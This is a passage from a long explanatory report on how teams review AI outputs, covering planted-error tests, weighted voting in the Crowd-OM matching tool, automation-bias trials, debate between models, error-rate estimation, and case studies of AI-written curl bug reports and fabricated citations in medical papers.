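Researchers usually plant errors so that they know which outputs are wrong. Planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own because they can clash with the surrounding text, or harder to notice because someone who invents an error to mislead physicians can choose an unusually convincing one.

Writing style can also reveal a planted error. *MedFabric* (2026), a study of fabricated medical statements, points out that earlier collections paired true statements written by people with false ones written by language models. A program can then pick out the false statements from style alone. The German abstracts avoided this problem because GPT-5 wrote both the true and the false ones.

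People are probably worse than programs at using such differences. In *Confidence without consensus?*, clinicians judged whether a person or a language model had written each of a set of urology abstracts. They correctly identified 49.3% of the AI-written abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones, or about 53% of all those they classified, which is little better than chance. Style is therefore unlikely to explain much of what experts catch.

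The difficulty of the cases probably matters more. Researchers can plant an error in a case that any competent doctor would get right, but a model's natural errors tend to fall on difficult cases, where the doctor is also less sure. If so, experiments with planted errors overstate how well experts catch errors in practice, and so does a team's test of its reviewers if the wrong matches are as easy to reject as ConferenceFurniture.

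Experiments could also overstate how well experts catch errors, because they include so many. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, the advice one group received was wrong in half the cases, and the advice was wrong for 30% of the main set of mammograms. Readers who see that many errors have a good chance of noticing a problem. A better system might be wrong once in fifty cases, and an expert who has approved 49 correct outputs has little reason to look closely at the next one.

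## Organising a review when experts are few

Expert time runs out quickly. If a careful check takes five minutes, three experts who each check 600 disputed matches need 50 hours apiece. A team can add non-experts and combine everyone's votes, but then it has to decide how much each vote counts. It can also give reviewers better support or send experts only the hardest items.

### How Crowd-OM works

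Crowd-OM, which Qiang and colleagues described in May 2026, is designed to combine the votes of experts and non-experts. A developer uploads a system's matches between two vocabularies, Crowd-OM finds the disputed ones, and registered users review them. Developers can't review their own system's matches. Reviewers see the two concepts side by side, with their descriptions and their places in each vocabulary, and mark the pair "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent". A match passes if its score is above 50%, or above a higher threshold in fields such as biomedicine.

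To decide whose votes should count more, Crowd-OM mixes in hidden test pairs with known answers. The correct pairs are matches found in both the system's output and the reference. Some of the wrong pairs come from the rule that each concept may have only one match. For example, if the system and the reference both match Chair with Chairman, then Chair paired with any other class must be wrong. Other wrong pairs are disputed matches that contradict the logic of the vocabularies. A reviewer's trust score is the share of test pairs they get right.

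These test items are probably easier than the real ones, because the system and the experts already agree on many of the answers. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could do well on the test items and badly on the rest. If the system and the reference share an error, such as the one with Event in the defence vocabularies, an expert who spots it is trusted less despite being right. A team with a little expert time to spare could avoid both problems by drawing its test items from near misses that its experts have already settled.

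Crowd-OM also fills in answers that follow logically from the ones a reviewer has given. If a reviewer matches A with B and, in another pair of vocabularies from the same field, B with C, the system infers that A matches C. It also marks competing matches for the same concept as not equivalent. It labels the inferred answers and shows the logic behind them. Inferring answers saves work but can spread mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly approves ConferenceChair as the match for Chair, the system also marks the correct match, Chairman, as not equivalent.

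Reviewers can change any answer later, and Crowd-OM recalculates the result. For example, an American reviewer who learns that a vocabulary is Australian can correct the match for NCI. Changing the answer to a test item also changes the reviewer's trust score, and therefore the weight of all their other votes.

### Why the weighted score can overrule the experts

Crowd-OM calculates the score of a match as follows:

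score = (sum of the trust scores of the reviewers who approve) / (number of reviewers)

Suppose three experts each have a trust score of 0.9 and seven non-experts each have 0.4. If only the non-experts approve a match, a majority vote accepts it, with 7 votes out of 10. The weighted score is 7 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.28, so Crowd-OM rejects the match, as the experts wanted. But if only the experts approve a match, the score is 3 × 0.9 / 10 = 0.27, and Crowd-OM rejects that match too.

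This happens because the formula divides by the number of reviewers. An approval adds the reviewer's trust score, while any rejection adds zero. Even if all ten reviewers approve, the score is only 0.55, so one expert or two non-experts can block any match. If the average trust score is 0.5 or less, no match can pass.

Dividing by the total trust, 5.5, would not solve the problem. The score would be 0.51 when only the non-experts approve and 0.49 when only the experts do, so the non-experts would outvote the experts in both cases.

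### Log-odds weights

A better rule gives each reviewer a weight based on the odds that they are right:

weight = ln(trust / (1 − trust))

The team adds the weights of the reviewers who approve, subtracts the weights of those who reject, and accepts the match if the total is above zero. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors, provided the reviewers' true accuracy is known and certain assumptions hold.

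An expert with a trust score of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and a non-expert with 0.4 has a weight of −0.41. The three rules then compare as follows:

| Who approves | Plain majority | Crowd-OM score | Log-odds total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seven non-experts | 0.70, accept | 0.28, reject | −9.43, reject |
| Only the three experts | 0.30, reject | 0.27, reject | 9.43, accept |
| All ten | 1.00, accept | 0.55, accept | 3.75, accept |

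The log-odds total follows the experts in both disagreements. It is also higher when the non-experts reject the match than when they approve it. Someone who is right only 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions does worse than a coin toss, so their vote is evidence for the opposite answer. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes that giving that person's vote a negative weight amounts to reversing it, which is mathematically optimal but can cause problems in practice.

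A low trust score may be due to bad luck. A reviewer who guesses on ten test items has a 38% chance of getting four or fewer right. It is safer to give anyone below 0.5 a weight of zero, and in this example the experts would still decide every case.

The difference between the rules is large over many matches. Suppose each reviewer is right as often as their trust score suggests, on true and wrong matches alike, and that they make their errors independently. The same ten people would then produce these results:

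| Rule | True matches accepted | Wrong matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority of all ten | 50% | 24% |
| Crowd-OM score | 1% | 0.02% |
| Log-odds weights | 97% | 3% |
| Majority of the three experts alone | 97% | 3% |

Crowd-OM's score keeps out wrong matches by rejecting nearly everything. The log-odds rule works well, but no better than asking only the three experts, because the non-experts are too weak to add anything to the experts' answers.

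A group of more accurate non-experts can stand in for an expert. A majority of nine independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time is right about 90% of the time, as often as one expert in the example. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they are worse than chance, since a majority of seven who are each right 40% of the time is right only 29% of the time. Before recruiting a group, a team should check that its members are right more than half the time on the kind of match they will review.

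### What the weights assume

Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only truly restrictive assumption. Independence means that when one reviewer gets a match wrong, the others are no more likely to get it wrong too. If the three experts had trained together and always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right 90% of the time instead of 97%, and the log-odds total would overstate how certain the result was.

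Non-experts who all see the same suggestion are unlikely to make independent judgments. In the film experiments, most people who received AI advice gave the wrong answer, so a majority vote would have confirmed the model's error. Reviewers should at least vote without seeing each other's votes, and preferably before they see the model's answer.

The rule also assumes that true and wrong matches are equally common. If only 20% of disputed matches are true, the team should add ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, to every total.

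A single trust score also hides which way a reviewer tends to err. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of correct matches and 85% of wrong ones. They score 55% on a balanced test, so each of their votes gets a weight of 0.20. But their rejections are much more informative than their approvals, because they reject wrong matches three times as often as correct ones. With separate error rates, an approval gets a weight of ln(0.95/0.85), or 0.11, and a rejection gets ln(0.15/0.05), or 1.10. A team that uses non-experts to catch near misses should therefore record false acceptance and false rejection rates separately.

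Short tests are also a problem because a reviewer who gets ten out of ten has a trust score of 1, and so an infinite weight, which lets them outvote everyone else. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a smoothed version of the rule. In its simplest form, it adds one right and one wrong answer to each reviewer's record before calculating the odds. Ten out of ten then gives a weight of ln(11/1), or 2.40, and nine out of ten gives ln(10/2), or 1.61.

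In simulations of five voters with randomly chosen abilities, the smoothed weights did best at every test length. The unsmoothed weights needed about 60 test items per voter to beat a cruder rule that weights voters by how far their score is from 0.5. Few volunteers will answer 60 test items, so the smoothed weights are the better choice for most teams.

### How Qiang and colleagues tested Crowd-OM

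Qiang and colleagues evaluated trust weighting with 100 simulated reviewers rather than real people, on 45 datasets from six OAEI tracks, using matches from Agent-OM. They report that it clearly improved the results when 10% to 60% of the reviewers were experts. It was particularly useful when the weakest experts were right less than 85% of the time, which is probably common.

The simulation treated the reference as complete, counting every match found only in the reference as true and every match found only in Agent-OM's output as false. But Crowd-OM exists because references are incomplete, so the evaluation shows how well simulated votes reproduce the existing reference, not whether real votes would improve it.

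The simulated reviewers also made their errors at random, whereas real non-experts are likely to fall for the same near misses. To test pre-filling, Qiang and colleagues had the simulated reviewers answer at random and counted how many further answers the system filled in. It filled in the most when reviewers had answered between 30% and 80% of the starting pairs, but the test didn't measure how many of the filled-in answers were right.

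Crowd-OM's components are sensible, and a team could keep the hidden test items and revisable answers while replacing the scoring formula. The team would still need to test the modified system with real reviewers before relying on it.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Weighting votes doesn't make individual reviewers more accurate, but asking them for their own answer before showing them the system's can. For Chair, a reviewer would choose from the list of classes in Cmt before seeing that the system proposed ConferenceChair.

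Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested this order with 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. One group diagnosed difficult cases alone. The other group gave a diagnosis, saw a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5, and could then revise their answer. Participants corrected 85 of the 178 diagnoses that they first got wrong and GPT-5 got right. Only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

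That looks like very good protection against the model's errors, but the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the participant, so wrong suggestions could have spoiled correct answers at a higher rate than 1 in 69. The trial also had no group that saw the suggestion first, so it can't show that the order made the difference.

Asking for a first answer may also have a drawback. Participants who knew a suggestion was coming included the right diagnosis among their first three diagnoses in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for those who worked alone. Perhaps they put less effort into an answer they could revise. If so, a team should count first answers towards each reviewer's trust score, to give people a reason to take them seriously.

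*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared showing physicians a model's opinion before and after they gave their own answers, using 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the opinion. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first.

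The model alone scored about as well as either group or better, so people in this trial could score well by following it. The trial is therefore weak evidence about which order is better for catching errors. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the model's supposedly independent opinion then seemed to lean towards theirs, despite instructions to analyse the case first. To get two separate opinions, a team would need to keep the reviewer's answer out of the chat.

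Other evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier work in which committing to a judgment first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants, in which none of three measures intended to interrupt automatic acceptance reduced bias. Answering first is still worth trying for matches, because it takes little effort when the list of candidates is short and keeps the reviewers' errors more independent.

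### Explanations, sources and warnings

Explanations can help reviewers catch errors if everything needed to check them is in front of the reader. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave 80 university students ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5's answers were right on six questions and wrong on four. Each student saw the answers in one of four forms:

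| What students saw | Followed a correct answer | Found the right answer when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations improved the results in both columns that matter for review. Students who saw them were more accurate than the model, which scored 60%, but they still missed the right answer in more than half of the cases where the model was wrong. Each group had only 20 students and the experiment included only four wrong answers, so the result may depend on how easy those errors were to spot.

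The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles. Students given a model's written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the model's errors, the lowest rate of any form of help, though the differences could be due to chance.

Explanations had a worse effect on factual questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with a model that was right half the time. The researchers asked them not to search the web, but they could open the model's sources when it gave any. They agreed with the model's wrong answers this often:

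| What the answer included | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Neither an explanation nor sources | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 68.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The results probably differ because a law-school question contains the evidence needed to test an argument, while a factual question doesn't. *AI Watchdog* summarises five earlier studies, with 731 people, that fit this account. In them, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A reviewer can quickly check a match explanation that quotes both definitions, but a non-expert can't check one that relies on how conference organisers usually use a word.

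Requiring the model to give a source helped, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may be because careful people open more sources. It would be better to also require the reviewer to do something, such as copy the line from the vocabulary file that settles the match.

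Another option is to show reviewers the evidence without the model's conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, with help from a separate fact-checking model. The researchers varied how much of that model's work the workers saw, and concentrated on sentences where its confidence was low.

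Workers without help were right on 69.3% of these sentences. Showing them search results and quotations from web pages raised this to 73.3%, and didn't make them less accurate when the model's verdict, which they weren't shown, was wrong. When workers also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they were right on about 85% of the sentences the model had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. But they did significantly worse than unaided workers on the sentences it had misjudged, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

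Warnings and confidence signals take less work to add than evidence. The 2026 trial with 72 physicians tested accuracy reminders and confidence colours as protection against automation bias. The DeepMind experiments are a reason for caution about the colours, because workers who saw the model's verdict with a confidence score relied on the verdict too much, even though the scores were fairly accurate and the page warned that it could be wrong. A low-confidence signal is useful for deciding who should review an item, but a reviewer who sees it next to a verdict may still follow the verdict.

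### Critiques and debate between models

If one model's explanation is persuasive whether or not it is right, a second model arguing the other side might expose weaknesses in that explanation. In a debate about Chair, one model would argue for Chairman and another for ConferenceChair, and the reviewer would decide between them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that most of them knew little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

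In another group, a single model argued for one statement and answered questions. Participants' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers had the model argue for the right and the wrong statement equally often, so someone who always believed it would have been right half the time. Participants did better after a debate, but more than 40% of them still chose the wrong statement.

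The benefit depends on the form of the debate. Jain and colleagues showed workers two full arguments for opposite verdicts, and neither side could reply. These workers were no more accurate than workers without help, and significantly less accurate than those who saw only the evidence. Their accuracy didn't fall on items where the model was wrong, so they may have ignored both arguments. Replies could be what makes a debate useful, but the two experiments also used different questions and models.

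Critiques have a similarly mixed record. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' outputs, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model compared its diagnosis with the physician's and commented on both. After reading its comments, physicians who had answered first improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

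Carro and colleagues also provide evidence from real people, which Crowd-OM lacks. After the debates, a simple vote was right 62.5% of the time and a weighted vote 65.3%. Individual participants were right about 61% of the time, so voting added one to four points. Discussion for three to ten minutes did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. For a team, collecting separate votes is easier than arranging a meeting and seems to work at least as well.

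Replacing the human judge with a model is riskier. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different starting beliefs and forced them to agree, the panel became less accurate. In panels that didn't have to agree, a lone copy with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone copy with the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. A team that uses models to argue or vote should use several kinds and let them disagree.

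### Sending the hard items to people

A team can save expert time by having people review only the items a model is unsure about. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured how often its verdicts agreed. When 62% or fewer of the usable runs gave the same verdict, people decided instead. This sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to human reviewers.

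| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| Model alone | 87.7% |
| Model, with people on the uncertain 15% | 89.3% |
| Model, with people who saw its evidence on the uncertain 15% | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the model overall, but on the sentences that were hard for the model, they got 71.3% right and it got 60.5%. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold by looking at results on the same sentences. Practice may also have contributed to the result in the last row, since some workers had taken part in earlier rounds.

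Routing items to reviewers by the model's confidence misses the errors it makes confidently. By these figures, the model misjudged about 236 sentences, but people reviewed only about 111 of those among their 280, leaving about 125 errors unreviewed. An expert should therefore also review a random sample of the items the model is confident about.

For ontology matching, a model's uncertainty isn't enough to decide who reviews a match, because a match that is hard for the model can be easy for a non-expert, for instance if a synonym in the vocabulary file settles it. The team should therefore apply the sorting rule for mismatches first. Where that rule lets non-experts decide, several can vote, with their votes weighted by log-odds, and an expert can review any match whose weighted total is close to zero.

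The best arrangement may change as reviewers gain experience. In a later round of the DeepMind experiments, unaided workers' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them on the uncertain ones, and seeing the model's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. A team should therefore keep giving reviewers some items without aid, to notice when the aid stops being useful.

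## Estimating how many errors get past the review

Reviewers will approve some wrong outputs however a team organises its review. The team can estimate how many from three numbers: e, the share of outputs that are wrong before the review; FA, the false acceptance rate; and FR, the false rejection rate.

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = (e × FA) / (e × FA + (1 − e) × (1 − FR))

The top of the fraction is the wrong outputs that reviewers approve, and the bottom is everything they approve, wrong or right.

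In an example with invented rates, 150 of 1,000 proposed matches are wrong. A non-expert accepts 70% of the wrong matches and 90% of the right ones, which makes 105 wrong and 765 right, so 12.1% of the accepted matches are wrong. An expert accepts 25% of the wrong matches and 95% of the right ones, so only 4.4% of the accepted matches are wrong.

A second expert with the same rates then checks what the first accepted, and a match is kept only if both accept it. If the two experts' misses are independent, the second catches 75% of the errors that the first missed. If the experts tend to miss the same errors, the second catches fewer, say 40%.

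| Review | Wrong matches accepted | Right matches rejected | Share of accepted matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 0 | 15.0% |
| One non-expert | 105 | 85 | 12.1% |
| One expert | 37.5 | 42.5 | 4.4% |
| Two experts, independent misses | 9.4 | 83 | 1.2% |
| Two experts, second catches 40% of the first's misses | 22.5 | 83 | 2.8% |

The non-expert removes 45 wrong matches but also 85 right ones, so this review is worth having only if a wrong match does about twice as much harm as a missing one.

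The error rate before the review matters as much as the reviewer. If 40% of the matches were wrong instead of 15%, the same expert would leave 14.9% wrong, which is worse than the non-expert's result on the batch with 15% wrong.

### Planted errors

A team can plant items with known answers among the real ones, as Crowd-OM does. The share of planted wrong items that reviewers accept estimates the false acceptance rate, and the share of planted correct items they reject estimates the false rejection rate.

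Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. The table assumes that an expert approves exactly a quarter of the planted errors. The last column shows the formula's result at each end of the range of uncertainty, with the other two rates as before.

| Planted errors | Approved | 95% range for the false acceptance rate | Share of accepted matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 11% to 47% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
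| 40 | 10 | 14% to 40% | 2.6% to 7.0% |
| 100 | 25 | 18% to 34% | 3.1% to 6.0% |
| 400 | 100 | 21% to 30% | 3.8% to 5.2% |

A test with 20 planted errors can expose a very careless reviewer but little more. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, using 177 planted errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers, and the best systems' catch rates were still uncertain by five to seven percentage points either way. Catch rates can also vary by subject. One of the best systems, based on GPT-5.5, caught 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, so a rate measured on conference vocabularies may not hold for anatomy.

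Planted errors have also shown that real experts can miss a larger share of errors than the invented expert does. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In the example, a reviewer who missed errors at that rate would leave 11% to 12% wrong, about as many as the non-expert, even if they rejected just 5% of the right matches.

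The planted errors should be nearly correct, like the model's own errors. Errors that passed review and turned up later, when someone used the matches, are better material than the wrong matches that experts rejected in earlier batches. Experts caught all of the rejected ones, so those are probably easier to spot.

Some kinds of error may escape every reviewer. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The physicians, by contrast, caught omissions about as often as other errors. Planted matches can't test for omissions.

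Litvak also found that the systems' misses were partly correlated. A team can check whether its own experts' misses are correlated by giving two experts the same planted errors and measuring how often the second catches errors the first approved. A precise estimate takes many planted errors. If the first expert approves 25 out of 100 and the second catches 10 of those 25, that catch rate is 40%, but the 95% range is 23% to 59%. Until a team has measured this, it should plan with the 2.8% rather than the 1.2%.

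### Re-checking a random sample

The other method uses the model's own errors. The team draws a random sample of the matches that reviewers accepted and has an expert check them again, slowly and with all the sources. The share found to be wrong is a direct estimate of the error rate among accepted matches. If the expert finds 9 errors in 200 accepted matches, the estimate is 4.5%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 2% to 8%.

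Re-checking some of the rejected matches as well gives all three rates. Suppose that reviewers accepted 845 matches and rejected 155, and that 27 of 100 re-checked rejections were correct matches. Scaling up the re-checked samples gives about 38 wrong matches accepted and 113 rejected, or 151 wrong matches in total. The false acceptance rate is therefore 38/151, or about 25%. Reviewers also rejected about 42 correct matches, for a false rejection rate of about 5%.

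The audit can underestimate the error rate because the second checker can miss the same errors as the first. If 4.4% of the accepted matches are wrong but the second checker recognises only 40% of those, the measured error rate will be 1.8%. Planted errors don't have this problem, because the team knows the answers, so it makes sense to use both methods.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) estimated how many mistakes an AI program misses when it checks published AI papers. Researchers re-checked all 316 mistakes that the program reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes, and the program found 60% of them. If real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, combining the two results gives an estimate of about 440 mistakes in the 60 papers, of which the program missed about 175.

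If a reviewer checks n outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so 60 clean checks rule out only rates above 5%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how many clean checks would justify no longer checking a model's outputs. If checking an output takes 5 minutes on average, repairing an error takes 10, and an error that gets through wastes 600, then checking saves time as long as more than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. To show that a model's error rate is below that threshold, a team would have to check 352 outputs and find no errors.

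### When errors are rare

The formula treats the false acceptance rate as fixed, but it may rise as the model improves and errors become rarer. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, has raised the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40% or more. Radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices.

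When targets are rare, the main change Caruso and colleagues report is in how much evidence people need before saying a target is present. People don't seem to get worse at telling targets from other things. According to a leading theory, they also stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to lapses of attention.

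Suppose a better model in the worked example gets only 20 of the 1,000 matches wrong. An expert who still accepted 25% of wrong matches would leave 5, or 0.5% of the accepted ones. If the rarity of errors tripled the false acceptance rate to 75%, 15 would remain, or 1.6%. That is still well below the 4.4% left with the weaker model, so the higher false acceptance rate doesn't cancel the benefit of a better model. But the expert would spend the same hours to remove only 5 errors.

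Nobody seems to have shown the low-prevalence effect yet in people who review a language model's outputs. Deciding whether two concepts match isn't much like searching an image. It is closer to the task in an experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, where people judged whether two photographs of strangers showed the same person. The effect appeared only when they learned after each answer whether it was right. Most reviewers of matches get no such feedback, so they may be less affected than airport screeners.

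Lijo ran the closest test on model outputs, but used an AI as the reviewer. The AI checked short briefs drafted by another model, each containing nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Lijo tested the effect of understating the error rate, not the effect of rarely encountering errors, but the result is still a good reason not to tell reviewers that a model is almost always right.

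Most remedies for missing rare targets have not worked well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several that one research group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also caused more false alarms. Planted targets don't seem to solve the problem either, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieve.

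Planting errors can also distort the measurement. Adding 50 planted errors to 1,000 matches that contain 20 real ones raises the share of wrong matches from 2% to 6.7%, and reviewers who meet more errors may become more alert than usual. A team whose model makes few errors should plant a few at a time over several weeks.

Combining votes relies on reviewers judging independently, and rare targets can also make their judgments less independent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which covers tasks such as spotting rare blood cells, points out that people who all see the same low rate of targets can develop the same bias.

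### What the review costs

If a careful check takes five minutes, the first expert needs 83 hours for the 1,000 matches, and the second needs 70 hours for the 845 that the first accepted. The first expert removes 112.5 errors, spending 44 minutes of checking per error. The second removes 28 more if the two experts' misses are independent, at two and a half hours per error, or 15 if the second catches only 40% of the first's misses, at nearly five hours per error. If repairing a wrong match takes 50 minutes, as in the earlier example about cautious and aggressive matchers, the first expert saves slightly more time than the checking takes, and the second saves less. In medicine, a second expert could easily be worthwhile.

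Now suppose the team has only 40 expert hours, enough to check 480 of the 1,000 matches. It has three choices:

- Hold back the other 520. The accepted matches are still 4.4% wrong, but there are only about 406 of them, and the backlog grows with each batch.
- Accept the other 520 unchecked. Then 10.4% of all accepted matches are wrong.
- Check all 1,000 in 2.4 minutes each. The result depends on how many more errors the expert misses when hurried.

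Lijo's model of checking provides a rough estimate for the hurried review. It assumes that the chance of still not having found an error shrinks by the same proportion every minute. An expert who misses 25% of errors in five minutes would then miss 51% in 2.4 minutes, and 8.7% of the accepted matches would be wrong. That is better than leaving half of the matches unchecked. But the model also assumes that every minute is useful from the start, which is doubtful for a near miss. If it takes three minutes to find the definitions in the vocabulary files, an expert with 2.4 minutes can only compare the two labels, and the team would do better to check fewer matches properly and choose them by risk.

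### The bug reports at curl

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet. He wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that about 20% of that year's reports of security flaws were worthless AI-written text, and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe a real vulnerability. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. Some of them had only three hours a week for curl.

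According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg tried to filter the reports by asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Early in 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

The false reports then largely disappeared, but the workload grew. By April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Ending the rewards may have helped reduce the false reports, but better models probably did too, since he thinks almost every report now involves AI. In his weekly report in October, Stenberg counted about ten new vulnerability reports a day. If each still took as long to review as in 2025, they would require 15 to 120 hours of work a day.

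Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that since 26 October, curl has put reports of low or medium severity on a public page, where anyone can help assess them. Only the serious reports, where mistakes would do more harm, stay private. He accepts that attackers will learn of some minor flaws a little earlier.

A batch from November shows what the reviewers now have to sort. Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers' verdicts, from Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, were:

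| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug, not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In most of these cases (41), the scanner found a real problem but usually put it in too serious a category. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. A reader who checked only whether the bug existed would have approved all 41. The completely wrong report was the most dangerous, because its recommended fix would have introduced the flaw it described into correct code.

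These figures give the error rate before review, which is e in the formula. We can't calculate a false acceptance rate from them because nobody has independently re-checked the maintainers' verdicts.

### Invented references in medical papers

For published papers, by contrast, there is a count of the errors that got past review, but not of the errors in the submitted manuscripts. *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), describes a program that examined 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references in these papers, the program could check the 97.1 million that had an identifier in PubMed, the main index of medical research. It compared each reference with the record for its identifier, used a language model to screen out differences that were only in formatting, and searched four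 databases for the titles that remained. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the databases had its title.

The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. That is one in 24,000 references, but the share of papers with at least one has risen quickly:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

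Most of the affected papers had only one or two fake references, but CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) mentions a paper on urinary surgery in which 60% of the 30 checked references were invented. The invented references fitted the paper's narrow topic and carried the names of real urologists.

The audit shows that peer review lets invented references through, probably because reviewers seldom look them up. Topaz and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, and conclude that checking references is not a standard part of peer review. Problems also tend to remain after publication. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers had not been corrected.

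But we can't calculate a catch rate from the audit, because nobody knows how many invented references authors submitted. Peer review stopped about 19% of them if journals received 5,000 and about 90% if they received 40,000, and the published papers would look the same either way. For the same reason, the rise since 2023 could mean that reviewers have become worse at catching fakes or that they are catching the same share of a growing number. Topaz and colleagues think language models are a likely cause of the rise, but they also mention paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in what PubMed indexes.

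The number of fabricated references that got past review is uncertain. Three people re-checked 500 entries without knowing the program's verdicts and put its precision at 91%, so perhaps 3,700 of the 4,046 references it flagged are fabricated. The check did not estimate recall. The program skipped 23% of references, including any invented ones without a PubMed identifier, so the true number could be a good deal higher.

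A publisher could measure its own catch rate by running the same program on manuscripts as they arrive and again on the papers it accepts. Topaz and colleagues recommend checking manuscripts on arrival, but their purpose is to stop the references before peer review begins.

### Invented citations in court

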